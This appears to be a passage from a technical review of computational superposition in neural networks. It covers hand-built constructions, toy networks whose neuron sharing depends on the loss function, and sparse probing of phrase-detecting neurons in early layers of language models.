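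ReLU(2z − 1/2) − ReLU(2z − 3/2)

turns every z up to 1/4 into exactly 0 and every z from 3/4 upwards into exactly 1. This rounding acts on the n compressed values, so the network doesn't need a separate threshold for each of its F features. The next stage then starts with a clean code, and any number of stages can follow one another without errors building up.

The basic design assumes that at most two inputs are present. Each time that limit rises by one, the required width roughly doubles.

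### Why the two capacities differ

For circuits with many layers, the two constructions reach different sizes. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, n neurons per layer can emulate a circuit with n^(3/2) features per layer in one construction and close to n² in the other:

| Task | Treatment of errors | Width, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of m separate inputs | small error remains | log⁸(m)/ε² |
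| All pairs of m superposed inputs | small error remains | √m/ε², times logarithms |
| Any sparse circuit with m features per layer | error reduced at every second layer | m^(2/3) × s², times logarithms |
| Any F chosen ANDs, stage after stage | error removed by thresholding | √F × log F |

The first three rows come from Hänni and colleagues and the last from Adler and Shavit. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) attributes the gap to how each construction passes features on. The n^(3/2) construction uses linear readouts that are only approximately correct, while the other applies a threshold after each stage.

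They also derive the smallest error that a linear readout can have. Suppose F features share n dimensions, and each readout returns exactly 1 for its own feature. Put the response of every readout to every feature in an F × F table. Its diagonal entries are all 1 and add up to F. Since everything in the table passes through n dimensions, the squares of all entries must add up to at least F²/n. The diagonal accounts for F of that, and the rest is interference. The average squared interference is therefore at least

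(F − n) / (n(F − 1))

With 100 features and 50 neurons, this is about 0.01, so a readout typically picks up about 0.1 from each of the other features present. When features far outnumber neurons, the typical interference is at least about 1/√n. The earlier calculation for superposed inputs used an error of this size, which led directly to m^(2/3).

A threshold avoids this floor. If three other features each add 0.1 to a readout, the total of 0.3 is below a cut-off of 0.5, so the thresholded answer is exactly right.

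Thresholds can also fail when too many features are present at once. Borobia and colleagues calculated how many can be present before at least one feature has no threshold that works for every combination. For random codes with twice as many features as neurons, the limit was about three features with 50 neurons and about eight with 400. These are worst-case limits, so failures beyond them may be rare. But once the number of features present exceeds about half the number of neurons, no code with clearly more features than neurons can guarantee a working threshold for every feature.

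Shi and colleagues disagree that exactness explains the difference between the published widths. Applying a cut-off makes any linear readout exact if its error is always below one half, so exactness by itself requires almost nothing extra. They attribute the difference to the tasks, the number of features present, the depth and the share of inputs on which each guarantee holds.

For a single layer, this objection is decisive. Universal AND needs so few neurons because it is one fixed task, and no threshold would let a layer of that size compute an arbitrary selection of ANDs. For many layers, thresholding does matter, because any remaining error enters the next computation. But Adler and Shavit also save neurons by using smaller codewords. They give each light input about log F neurons, whereas Universal AND gives each input about √n, so each of their neurons collects errors from far fewer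 features. Nobody has yet separated these two effects by changing only one of them.

### How errors grow from layer to layer

Suppose a layer computes ReLU(x + y − 1) and both inputs are 0.01 too high. When both features are present, the result is 1.02 instead of 1, so the error has doubled. If the next layer combines two such results, the error can double again. After six layers it can reach 0.64, which is too large for a cut-off of 0.5.

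Hänni and colleagues' definition of a readout limits its error on every input, because being able to separate "present" from "absent" with a cut-off at every layer isn't enough. If a feature has a value of 0.501 on some inputs where it is present and 0.499 on some where it is absent, the next layer receives almost the same signal for both. Hänni and colleagues give an example of two features, each perfectly separable by a cut-off, whose AND no single MLP layer can make separable. The inputs in this example lie arbitrarily close to the boundary on both sides, and a layer with finite weights can't turn an arbitrarily small difference into a clear one.

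Their solution is to insert a correction layer after each layer that computes ANDs. The correction has to work in superposition too, because a layer with n neurons can't give each of its many features its own rounding step. As Shi and colleagues describe it, the method uses a random code in which each feature contributes −1, 0 or +1 to each neuron. When only a few features are present, each neuron's correct value is a small whole number. A piecewise-linear function rounds the actual value towards that number, producing a cleaner version of the same code.

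The correction works only if the incoming interference is no larger than on the order of 1/√n and there are no more than about n^(3/2) features. Under these conditions, it reduces the interference enough to offset the growth in the next AND layer. A network that alternates AND layers with correction layers can therefore emulate an L-layer circuit in 2L layers, even when L is very large.

The guarantee holds only if at most s features are present at each step of the circuit, not just at the input. The width grows with s², so doubling the number of present features quadruples the number of neurons needed. The guarantee covers all but a negligible fraction of inputs. Shi and colleagues describe the supporting argument as a proof sketch with draft material, so this result is less secure than the one for a single layer. Hänni and colleagues suggest that a network can store and compute with about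 n² features, but this is an informal estimate, not a theorem.

If trained language models correct errors in this way, small disturbances to their activations should have little effect, while larger ones should change the output more abruptly. Hänni and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Heimersheim and Mendel on GPT-2 small, an early language model, in which small changes to the activations that real text produces hardly altered the output. Hänni and colleagues call these plateaus weak evidence for error correction, since a plateau doesn't show what mechanism produces it. Borobia and colleagues cite 2026 perturbation experiments by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim as evidence that large language models correct errors in a way specific to individual features.

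## Codes learned by small trained networks

Hand-built networks prove that shared neurons can compute more functions than there are neurons, but they don't show that training can produce such weights. To test this, researchers choose the features for a task and train networks small enough that they can inspect every weight.

An early example is the network that Elhage and colleagues trained to output the absolute value of each of its inputs. Since

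|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

the obvious solution gives each input two neurons, one that fires for positive values and one that fires for negative values, and adds them up. With 100 inputs and only 40 neurons, there aren't enough for that. When many inputs were present at once, the network reserved its neurons for the most important inputs. As the inputs became sparser, more and more neurons responded to several of them. In one arrangement, a shared neuron disturbs one of its two outputs much more than the other, and a second neuron pushes the disturbed output below zero, where a final ReLU removes the error. So training can find ways for neurons to share work, though this is still some distance from a regular code with a codeword for every input.

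### A hundred functions from fifty neurons

In 2025 Braun and colleagues presented a network that seemed to go much further. It had 50 ReLU neurons and 100 inputs, each either 0 or a random value between −1 and 1. It was trained to output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for every input xᵢ. A residual connection added each xᵢ directly to the neurons' output, so the neurons only had to produce the 100 ReLU terms.

Fifty neurons can compute 50 of these functions exactly, one each, and ignore the other 50. An input that is present is positive half of the time, and its square then averages 1/3, so ignoring it gives an average squared error of 1/6. This "naive" solution ignores half of the inputs, so its average error is 1/12, or about 0.083, per feature. Jai, Sara and Stefan re-examined the trained network in a post on the forum LessWrong and put its loss (the error that training reduces) at about 0.06. Its weights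 also favoured no feature over any other. Both facts suggested that the network was computing all 100 functions.

The extra performance turned out to have another source. In the original design, a fixed random matrix gives each input its own direction in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and the transpose of the same matrix reads the outputs. Random directions in that space overlap by about 1/√1,000, or 0.03. The residual connection therefore delivers each xᵢ together with roughly 3% of every other input present, with a random sign. To produce the right output, the neurons have to correct for this as well, so their real target is

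ReLU(xᵢ) + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

where M, the "mixing matrix", holds the corrections. Bhagat and colleagues, the same team writing up the work as a paper, found that the network's advantage grows with the size of M and vanishes without it.

The post reports that the trained network did no better than the naive solution when M was set to zero. As the entries in M grew from zero, the loss first fell almost linearly, then rose. A purely random M gave similar behaviour to the original, and a random symmetric M gave almost the same numbers.

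Braun and colleagues had considered another explanation, that mixing only aids training and doesn't itself lower the loss. If so, a network trained with mixing should keep its advantage when the mixing stops. Jai and colleagues moved such a network to the clean task and kept training it there. Its loss immediately jumped to the naive level or above.

The messier target is easier to approximate, probably because mixing makes it larger in some directions of the input space and smaller in others. On the clean task, all 100 directions are equally worth computing, and 50 neurons can cover about half of them. With mixing, the network can use its neurons where the target is large and lose little accuracy elsewhere. The trained weights are consistent with this explanation, since the neurons' directions lie mostly in the 50-dimensional subspace where M has positive eigenvalues and so adds to the target.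 The team also built weights directly from M, without training, and these beat the naive solution too, though over a narrower range of mixing strengths. They did not fully work out the trained network's method, which is why their paper's title includes the word "probably".

### Why squared error doesn't reward sharing

Without the mixing, the task is a clean test of computational superposition, because a network can then beat the naive solution by much only by sharing neurons between features. But networks trained on this clean task with squared error don't share neurons. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim confirmed this with 100 inputs and 50 neurons. The network computed half of the features almost perfectly and ignored the other half.

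In another LessWrong post, Linda and Phil explain why by comparing ways to store more features than there are neurons. Their smallest case has two neurons and three features, exactly one of which is present. If the network drops one feature, the loss is 1 when that feature is present and 0 otherwise, which averages 1/3. If two features share a neuron instead, the best guess when that neuron fires is 1/2 for each. The loss is then 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 on two inputs out of three, which also averages 1/3.

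The third option is superposition, with the three directions 120 degrees apart. If the readout multiplies everything by g, the present feature gets g and the other two get −g/2 each, so the loss is

(1 − g)² + 2(g/2)²

This is smallest at g = 2/3, where it equals 1/3. All three options are tied. If the loss is instead the fourth power of the error, the same calculations break the tie:

| Encoding of three features in two neurons | Squared error | Fourth power |
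|---|---|---|
| Drop one feature | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Two features share one neuron | 1/3 | 1/12 |
| Three directions 120 degrees apart | 1/3 | 1/27 |

The fourth power penalizes one large error far more than several small ones. An error of 1 adds as much to the loss as 10,000 errors of 0.1, whereas under squared error it adds only as much as 100 of them.

The tie also holds at the size of the disputed network. With 100 features and 50 neurons, the squared interference that one feature causes in the 99 others adds up to at least 1, on average over features, because of the floor on linear readouts. If the network scales its outputs by g, the squared error from one present feature of strength 1 is at best

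(1 − g)² + g²

The minimum loss is 1/2, at g = 1/2. Computing half of the features perfectly and ignoring the rest also gives an average loss of 1/2. For the fourth-power loss, suppose the interference is spread evenly, with about 0.1g on each of the 99 other outputs. The loss is then (1 − g)⁴ + 0.0101g⁴, which has a minimum of about 0.006 at g = 0.82. Ignoring half of the features still gives an average loss of 1/2.

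A tie in loss between the naive and shared solutions doesn't explain why squared error so consistently produced the naive one. Linda and Phil argue that when the losses are equal, anything else in the experiment that discourages sharing will determine which solution the network learns. In the ReLU task, inputs that are present together probably do this. Suppose one input is 0.8 and another is −0.8, and both feed the same neuron with equal weights. They cancel before the ReLU, so the neuron doesn't fire for the first input when it should, a problem that a neuron with only one input never has.

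The mathematics is incomplete when more than one feature is present, but small experiments support it. These experiments trained linear networks to compress three to five features into two neurons and then restore them. With one feature present at a time, squared error gave a different arrangement in every run, often with two features in nearly the same direction, while the fourth power of the error kept the directions apart. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for choosing one correct answer from many, gave the clearest separation. Binary cross-entropy, another common loss, separated three features but represented only two when there were four or five.

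Networks trained with squared error can still use superposition. The storage network that arranged five features in a pentagon was trained this way, but it passes its outputs through a ReLU with a bias, which removes small and negative interference before the loss is computed. The tie applies to outputs that are plain weighted sums.

### The code that the fourth power produced

In 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried a loss that penalizes large errors more heavily, as a commenter on the post by Jai and colleagues had suggested. Their network has 100 inputs, 50 ReLU neurons without biases and 100 linear outputs, with no residual connection. Each input is nonzero with probability 0.02, so two are nonzero on average, and the nonzero values are random between −1 and 1. The target for each output is exactly ReLU(xᵢ), and the loss is the average fourth power of the error.

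The network trained on the fourth power of the error handled all 100 features about equally well. The spread was measured as the standard deviation of the per-feature errors divided by their mean, which would be 1 if half of the features had no error and the other half had equal errors. Training on squared error gave a ratio of 0.999, while training on the fourth power gave about 0.03. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 gave similarly small ratios, so the result is not specific to the fourth power.

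On the fourth-power loss, the naive solution is about 28 times worse than the trained network, or 26 times worse if a constant is added to the outputs it ignores. A random network is about 56 times worse. This is no better than always outputting zero, which ignores twice as many features as the naive solution and so has twice the loss.

The input weights fall into two distinct groups. Most are around −0.02, and the rest are around 0.34. The neurons with a large weight from a feature form that feature's codeword. Without being designed to, the network learned codewords of five to seven neurons each, with each neuron belonging to 10 to 12 codewords.

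A positive input makes the neurons in its codeword fire in proportion to its value, while all the other neurons receive a slightly negative sum and stay silent. A negative input silences the neurons in its codeword and raises the others only slightly. Each neuron in the codeword therefore computes the required ReLU, and the readout combines them. Using several neurons per feature reduces the error when two inputs cancel at a shared neuron. If the inputs are again 0.8 and −0.8, but each feature has five neurons and they share one, only the shared neuron is affected, and the average over the first feature's neurons is 0.64 instead of 0.8. If both features depended entirely on the same neuron, the result would be 0.

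The readout is close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, the linear map that comes nearest to undoing them. Because codewords overlap little, such a readout takes each feature mostly from the neurons in its own codeword. When a single input is present, the output is only about 0.81 of the correct value, because shrinking every output also shrinks the interference in the many outputs that should be 0. The rough calculation above, which ignores inputs that occur together, gave a best scale of 0.82.

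### Moving one feature's activity onto another's neurons

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested whether the network distinguishes features by how strongly each neuron in a group fires, and not just by which ones fire. They took the activation values that feature i produces on its own codeword, placed them on the neurons in feature j's codeword, and passed the result to the readout. For every pair of features with codewords of equal length, the readout's largest output was for j. It should have been for i if the activation strengths carried the feature's identity.

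This is direct evidence of a pattern code in the sense used here, because each neuron serves about 11 features and the set of neurons determines the answer. The transplant acts on the network's own readout, but only one feature is present at a time, so it doesn't test how well the code works when features collide.

They next tried to replace the network with a much shorter description. They kept the list of codewords but gave every large weight one common value and every small weight another, and they used a scaled pseudoinverse as the readout. The list and three numbers then determine the whole network, whose loss was 1.13 times that of the original. They also tried codewords that had never been near a training run:

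| Input weights | Readout | Loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| As trained | As trained | 1.00 |
| Learned codewords, each weight fitted separately | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.05 |
| Learned codewords, two weight values | Trained freely | 1.06 |
| Learned codewords, two weight values | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.13 |
| Designed codewords, equal use of neurons, small overlaps | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.12 |
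| Random codewords, small overlaps | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.36 |
| Designed codewords, equal use of neurons, overlaps left to chance | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.67 |
| Random codewords, overlaps left to chance | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.90 |

The best designed code has five neurons per feature and uses every neuron equally often. To reduce the overlaps, a program repeatedly swapped neurons between codewords and kept each swap that didn't increase the sum of squared overlaps. Five may work best because, with fifty neurons, a hundred codewords of length six must include some that share more than one neuron. If no two shared more than one, each neuron could belong to at most nine codewords, because each codeword needs five of the other 49 neurons and none of those can be used twice. That would allow at most 75 codewords. For length five, the same count gives a limit of 120, slightly tighter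 than the 122 found earlier by counting pairs.

The particular codewords hardly matter, because many different sets of codewords have the suitable lengths and small, uniform overlaps that the network needs. This limits what a researcher can learn from a codeword in isolation, since it may be an arbitrary label.

The short description leaves about a tenth of the loss unexplained. Some of this comes from differences among the large weights. Neurons that belong to more codewords have smaller weights, which accounts for about two thirds of the variance in these weights. Yet the best-fitting weights vary almost as much in a designed code where every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords, so something else must also affect them. The trained readout also differs slightly from a pseudoinverse in ways that are not fully explained.

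Restoring the random embedding in 1,000 dimensions gave the same solution, with a transplant success rate of 99.9%. In a larger network with 1,000 features, 500 neurons and a 500-dimensional embedding, the errors were again spread evenly over the features, but the researchers did not check the codewords. There is therefore good evidence of computational superposition in the strict sense in the smaller network, which approximates 100 nonlinear functions with 50 neurons and has no mixing to exploit in its clean target.

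### How much better than chance?

Random codewords did respectably in that comparison, which raises the possibility that training adds little beyond what almost any scattered code would provide. Borobia and colleagues trained 400 small networks with different losses, widths and sparsities, and compared the learned input weights with untrained random ones. For each code, they calculated the worst-case limit on how many features can be present if every feature is to have a working cut-off. With twice as many features as neurons, the average limits correspond to these numbers:

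| Neurons | Random weights | Trained on squared error | Trained on fourth power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 100 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| 200 | 6 | 1 | 8 |
| 400 | 8 | 1 | 10 |

The choice of loss matters far more than training itself. Squared error leaves at least one feature almost unreadable, as expected from a network that ignores half of them. Fourth-power error improves on random weights by only one or two features, and its relative advantage shrinks from 42% to 18% as the width grows. Borobia and colleagues trained every network for 50,000 steps, so the widest ones may have needed longer.

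Training a network to reduce its average loss does not directly optimize a worst-case limit. The benefit of training is clearer on the fourth-power loss itself, where random codewords give up to 1.9 times the loss of the trained code. Still, high capacity alone is poor evidence that a network has learned anything, because random weights already provide most of it.

### A network that works like a Bloom filter

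The networks described so far were trained to output the size of each input. In 2026, Alex Gibson trained a small ReLU network to output only which inputs were present. Each example contained a few tokens from a vocabulary much larger than the dimension of the residual stream, and each token had a random positive strength. The target distribution gave equal probability to every token present, regardless of strength, and zero to the others. The loss was the KL divergence from this target.

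The learned weights again fall into two groups. The neurons with large weights from a token serve as that token's "hash", a sparse codeword like those in a Bloom filter. The readout uses the same neurons, so the pattern of positive output weights exactly matches the pattern of large input weights.

Gibson's account of how the network uses these hashes has three steps:

1. The hashes of the tokens present add up in the residual stream. Entries that belong to several hashes, or to a strong token, are larger than the rest.
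2. The neurons cut the large entries down, so that every entry covered by at least one hash has about the same value.
3. The readout for each token adds up the entries in its hash. The total reaches its maximum only if the tokens present cover the whole hash.

The second step caps each value at b, so that one strong neuron cannot make up for a silent one, as it can in a plain sum of codewords. A ReLU and a residual connection are enough to do this, since x − ReLU(x − b) equals b for every x above b. Suppose three entries of a hash have the values 3, 1 and 0, and b is 1. Before the cap, they sum to 4, which is more than the 3 that a complete hash of ones would give. After the cap, they sum to only 2.

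The errors are also those of a Bloom filter, which may falsely report an item as present but never misses one that it contains. On most inputs, nearly all the probability went to the correct tokens in almost equal shares. On a small, clearly separate group of inputs, an absent token's hash happened to be covered, and that token received about the same share as the correct ones. Tokens with one uncovered neuron got much less. These errors are mild because the correct tokens still share the rest of the probability.

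Overlap between the hashes of tokens present on the same input reduces the chance of false alarms, contrary to the usual advice to keep overlaps small. Three hashes of five neurons each cover 15 neurons if they don't overlap, which gives 3,003 sets of five that would trigger a false alarm. If the three hashes overlap enough to cover only 12 neurons, there are 792 such sets. But which tokens will occur together can't be known in advance, and two hashes that overlap heavily are also easier to mistake for each other.

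The mechanistic evidence is good but incomplete. The large weights vary in size, so the readout totals for different tokens should also vary, by more than is consistent with the nearly equal probabilities. Gibson couldn't identify what in the network evens them out. He also didn't prove that the covered entries always match the hashes, though they did on every input he examined. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim report nearly the same gaps in their own analysis: uneven weights inside the codewords, a readout that differs slightly from the theoretical prediction, and a trained network that outperforms the designed ones.

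The two networks make it less likely that sparse binary codewords are an artifact of one task, since they were trained with different losses and different targets, only one of which preserves an input's size. But both networks are tiny, and Gibson says there is no evidence that language models use Bloom filters.

### A dense circuit for the AND of every pair

Theory predicts sparse codes most clearly for Universal AND, a task whose outputs are the ANDs of all pairs of inputs. In the construction by Hänni and colleagues, each neuron reads a small group of inputs and each pair has its own small set of neurons. In 2025, Adam Newgas trained a one-layer network on this task and limited the number of neurons so that outputs had to share them. Training produced a fully dense circuit, in which every neuron is useful for every output.

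A dense circuit has no silent neurons for a codeword to leave out. The readout has to add some neurons and subtract others, as it does in a layer with random weights. To see why this might suit the task, compare two untrained layers of 400 neurons. In the sparse one, each neuron reads a random 20% of the inputs with weight 1 and has a bias of −1. In the dense one, each neuron reads every input with a random weight of +1 or −1 and has no bias, and the readout for "A and B" is again the average of the same-sign neurons minus that of the opposite-sign neurons. These are the typical readouts, with their spread:

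| Present | Sparse layer | Dense layer |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 ± 0.07 |
| A and C | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 0 ± 0.09 |
| C and D | 0.04 ± 0.05 | 0 ± 0.09 |
| A, B and C | 1.2 ± 0.1 | 0.5 ± 0.09 |

The sparse layer makes a systematic error when only one member of the pair is present, because some of the pair's roughly 16 neurons also read C. In the dense layer, such errors have random signs and average out over all 400 neurons. The dense layer is weak in the last row, where a third input halves the signal. A dense code is therefore more attractive when more than two inputs are rarely present than when many are. The trained circuit may not have exactly these weights, but the comparison shows that a sparse code isn't always better, even for on-off features.

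The word "codeword" implies that a small group of neurons detects each pair. If every neuron contributes to every output, the set of neurons that fires still depends on the pair, but no small group can be called the detector for that pair. A researcher looking for small groups would find at most part of the mechanism.

### Reading the code from the weights

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) propose feature channel coding as a general account of how trained networks compute logical expressions such as "A and B". A feature channel is a set of neurons used to compute one feature. The feature's inputs all have matching weights on those neurons, so they push each neuron in the same direction, and the next layer reads the feature from the channel. Different channels share neurons, which makes the neurons polysemantic and causes interference. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit claim that training produces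 codes similar to those in Adler and Shavit's hand-built network, where every AND has its own codeword.

If this is right, one can decode a network without running it. Red Hat's *how neural networks might actually think* (2025), a plain-language account of the approach, compares this with reading a circuit's wiring diagram, as opposed to measuring the voltages in it. The exact values of the weights matter less than how they are arranged. For example, suppose a layer has six inputs and six neurons, and its weights have these signs:

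| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 | Neuron 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | + | + | + | − | − | − |
| B | + | + | + | − | − | − |
| C | − | − | + | + | + | − |
| D | − | − | + | + | + | − |
| E | + | − | − | − | + | + |
| F | + | − | − | − | + | + |

A and B both have positive weights on neurons 1, 2 and 3, but A and C share only neuron 3. Comparing the rows suggests that the layer combines A with B, C with D, and E with F. Neurons 1, 3 and 5 each respond to two pairs, so none of them alone is enough to identify the pairings. The output weights offer a check on these pairings, because the output for "A and B" should depend mainly on neurons 1 to 3.

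Adler, Alistarh and Shavit used this kind of analysis to give complete accounts of several small networks trained on logical expressions. They found the features from the signs of the weights and biases, without recorded activations or an additional network. The method therefore complements the transplant test, which starts from activity. Its success so far has depended on the researchers knowing what each input meant and which expressions the network had to compute. In a language model, a neuron's inputs are directions in the residual stream, and researchers would have to identify those directions before they could label the rows of such a table.

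### Which conditions produced which code

Training has now produced sparse codewords, dense circuits and no sharing at all, depending on the network:

| Network | What it must output | What training produced |
|---|---|---|
| Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, squared error | the ReLU of each input | one neuron each for half of the features |
| Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, fourth power | the ReLU of each input | codewords of five to seven neurons |
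| Braun and colleagues | the same, plus corrections for mixing | weights fitted to the mixing |
| Gibson | which tokens are present | sparse binary hashes |
| Newgas | the AND of every pair | a dense circuit |
| Adler, Alistarh and Shavit | chosen logical expressions | overlapping channels |
| The name-recognition network | whether a name is valid | mostly cancelling pairs |

Only the first two rows isolate a cause. They have the same task, sparsity and architecture, so the difference between their results must come from the loss function. Borobia and colleagues repeated the result at several widths. Sharing neurons replaces a few large errors with many small ones, and training produces sharing when this lowers the loss.

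Sparsity also matters, because codewords that are rarely active together rarely collide. In the absolute-value network, features shared neurons more as inputs became rarer. Jai and colleagues found a similar change in the disputed network with mixing present. When each input was present up to about 5% of the time, the weights were spread over all features. Above about 20%, half of the features each had a single neuron, and the network approximated the others with a constant. Sparse inputs are not sufficient, though, because training with squared error produced the naive solution even when each input was present only 2% of the time.

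The effect of the task is less clear. Gibson's network and the fourth-power network both produce a separate answer for each input, and an input's codeword serves only that answer. In Universal AND, each input contributes to many answers. With 100 inputs, each belongs to 99 pairs, which may favour neurons that are useful for all pairs. The name-recognition network produced only one answer and did not need to preserve anyone's identity. But these experiments also differ in their losses and in how many inputs are present, and nobody has yet trained networks on the same range of tasks under the same range of losses.

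Language models are trained with cross-entropy on their final next-token probabilities. No term in that loss compares a hidden feature with a correct value, so none of these losses applies directly to the inside of a language model. How much an error in "social security" matters depends on what later layers do with it. If they apply a cut-off, many small errors have no effect, and sharing neurons should be advantageous. If they pass the value on in a plain sum, sharing may be no better than giving the phrase its own neuron.

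## Word pairs in the early layers of language models

Researchers have looked for shared neurons directly in language models, because toy networks can't show what happens there. They began with two-word phrases, which every language model has to recognise and are easy to collect from text.

Language models need to recognise phrases because tokenizers split text by frequency, not meaning. "Harvard" is one token after a space but becomes "Har" and "vard" without one, as Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) point out in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. "Social security" is two tokens, and the phrase means something that neither word means alone. Busigin and Pinter (2026) show in *Inside the LLM Word Factory* that a model can fail to combine the pieces. They gave Llama 2-7B, an open model from Meta, the word "advanced" split in two different ways. After "ad" and "vanced", its next-token predictions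 were nearly the same as after the whole word. After "advance" and "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had started "draft" or "diet".

Merging tokens into words and phrases is called detokenization. According to *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025), Elhage and colleagues introduced the term in 2022 after finding neurons that respond to "Libertarian", which their tokenizer split into "Libert" and "arian".

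Attention first has to move information about the earlier token to the later token's position. Kamoda and colleagues found signs of this in the weights of GPT-2's first attention layer, without running the model. When the current token is "Jackson", one part of that layer gives its highest scores to "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". Other terms in the same weights give higher scores to nearby tokens, whatever they are. An MLP layer can then combine the two words. In the Pythia models that Gurnee's team studied, each layer's attention and MLP run in parallel, so the MLP in layer 0 receives information about only the current token, and layer 1 is the earliest that can detect a pair.

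### Why phrases suit shared neurons

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion possible pairs. Two different pairs, such as "social security" and "blood pressure", cannot end at the same position in a text, so they are well suited to sharing neurons.

Gurnee and colleagues explain the advantage by distinguishing two kinds of interference, alternating and simultaneous, and pairs of tokens cause only the alternating kind. Alternating interference occurs when feature A is present and B is absent, and the network must avoid detecting B. A cut-off usually prevents this error, because A's partial overlap with B produces a weaker signal than B itself would. Simultaneous interference occurs when A and B are both present, and the network must avoid treating the combination as an extra-strong A. This is harder, because medium and high totals must then be interpreted the same way and low totals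 differently.

Phrases also have sharp boundaries. "Social security" is the AND of two words, so the weakest activation with the phrase can be well above the strongest without it. By contrast, whether a text is in French depends on many small clues, and their total can fall anywhere between clearly French and clearly not.

However, only sequences of the same length are mutually exclusive. "High school" and "public high school" can end at the same token, and the text may also be legal or about sport. The layer still has to distinguish the phrase from those features.

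### How k-sparse probing works

A probe is a classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict a labelled property of the input. A k-sparse probe may use at most k neurons, so it shows which neurons carry the information as well as whether the layer has it. Gurnee and colleagues used such probes on seven Pythia models, released by the research group EleutherAI, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They covered over 100 features in ten categories, including parts of speech, programming languages and facts about people. For "social security" the procedure is:

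1. Collect 2,000 short passages that end in "social security", 4,000 that end in "social" plus some other word, and 4,000 that end in some other word plus "security".
2. Run the model and record the activations of one MLP layer at the last token.
3. Choose k neurons. The simplest method takes those whose average activation differs most between passages with and without the phrase.
4. Fit a linear classifier, meaning one weight per chosen neuron and a cut-off.
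5. Test it on passages it hasn't seen, then repeat for other layers and other values of k.

The third step is difficult to do exactly, because a layer of 8,192 neurons, as in the 1-billion-parameter model, contains about 92 billion sets of three. The team therefore compared quick rankings with a search that can prove its choice optimal among 50 preselected neurons, but which often ran out of time. They measured performance by the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of detections that are correct (precision) and R is the share of positive examples detected (recall). These are averages over all models and features, using the best layer for each:

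| How the neurons were chosen | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Largest difference in averages | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Optimal search with a time limit | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

A single well-chosen neuron achieves most of the performance of a group, and the quick ranking works almost as well as the slow search. The scores for random neurons look high partly because even a poor classifier can get a high F1 score when positive examples are common. A classifier that labels every example positive scores 0.67 if half of the examples are positive and 0.33 if a fifth are, as in the phrase data.

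The best k is not necessarily the size of the feature's codeword. If two neurons carry the same information about the test passages, a sparse probe gains nothing by including both, so the probe can miss neurons that belong to the group.

### The neurons for "social security"

The phrase experiments covered 21 compounds, including "blood pressure", "prime factors", "credit card" and "side effects". Gurnee and colleagues started with the thousand most common word pairs in the test portion of the Pile, a large text collection. They dropped pairs in which one word predicted the other with at least 30% probability, and kept those whose meaning differs clearly from that of the separate words.

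For each phrase they found many single neurons that separated the passages almost perfectly, but these neurons did not seem dedicated to the phrases when the team tested them on much more text. Neuron 111 in layer 1 of the smallest model fires for "prime factors", but also for "International Coven" (presumably the start of "International Covenant") and many other phrases. Across 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations came from German words beginning with "Schönhe".

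The probe couldn't have revealed this because every negative passage in its data contained one of the phrase's two words. It was therefore never tested on German words or unrelated phrases. Even on this narrow test, the neurons had higher recall than precision, meaning they gave more false alarms than misses.

Three neurons in one layer of the 1-billion-parameter model identify the phrase "social security" much better together than individually. Each fires for the phrase and mostly doesn't fire when only one of the words is present. Each also fires for many unrelated inputs, sometimes more strongly than for the phrase. But those inputs differ from neuron to neuron, so the sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens the team observed. The team published similar plots for all 21 phrases in layers 1 to 3, and believes this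 is the first example of neuron superposition in a real language model.

This fits the description of a pattern code, since several shared neurons identify the phrase and none does so alone. Computational superposition in the strict sense also requires more features than neurons, and the evidence for that is indirect. Twenty-one phrases are far fewer than 8,192 neurons, and nobody counted how many others the layer detects. Gurnee and colleagues argue that features must outnumber neurons because models recognise so many phrases and names. They suggest that GPT-3 probably has information about more people than it has neurons, which number roughly 5 million. Their argument is plausible, but it rests on an estimate for the whole model rather than a measurement of these layers.

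They did test whether the layer uses the neurons themselves or directions that have no special relation to individual neurons. They multiplied the activations by a random matrix, which turns each dimension into a random mixture of all neurons, and trained single-dimension probes on the result. In layers 1 to 4, the 50 best neurons detected the phrases better than the 50 best mixtures. A simple rotation like the one described at the start is therefore an unlikely explanation.

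The number of neurons for each phrase is less certain. Usually one to five stand out, but the rest of the top 50 still have high F1 scores. The probes' loss, which also reflects how confidently a probe separates the examples, fell steadily as the number of neurons used (k) grew, then abruptly stopped falling. The researchers think this point may show how many neurons the model uses for the phrase, so the three in the published example could be part of a larger group.

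### Large weights and negative biases

Gurnee and colleagues looked for a second sign of superposition in the weights. Their argument uses a larger version of the pentagon from the toy storage network, with n mutually exclusive features spaced evenly around a circle of radius α. One ReLU per feature, with bias b, should output exactly 1 for the feature present and 0 for all others. This requires

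α²(1 − cos(2π/n)) = 1 and b = −α² cos(2π/n)

| Features on the circle | Length of each direction | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | −0.45 |
| 20 | 4.5 | −19 |
| 100 | 22.5 | −506 |

Neighbouring directions get closer as the circle fills up, so the weights have to get larger and the bias more negative. The team therefore multiplied the length of each neuron's input weights by its bias, for every neuron in all seven models. The products were much more negative in the early layers than in the rest, as the argument predicts. They conclude that the first quarter of the MLP layers uses substantially more superposition than later ones.

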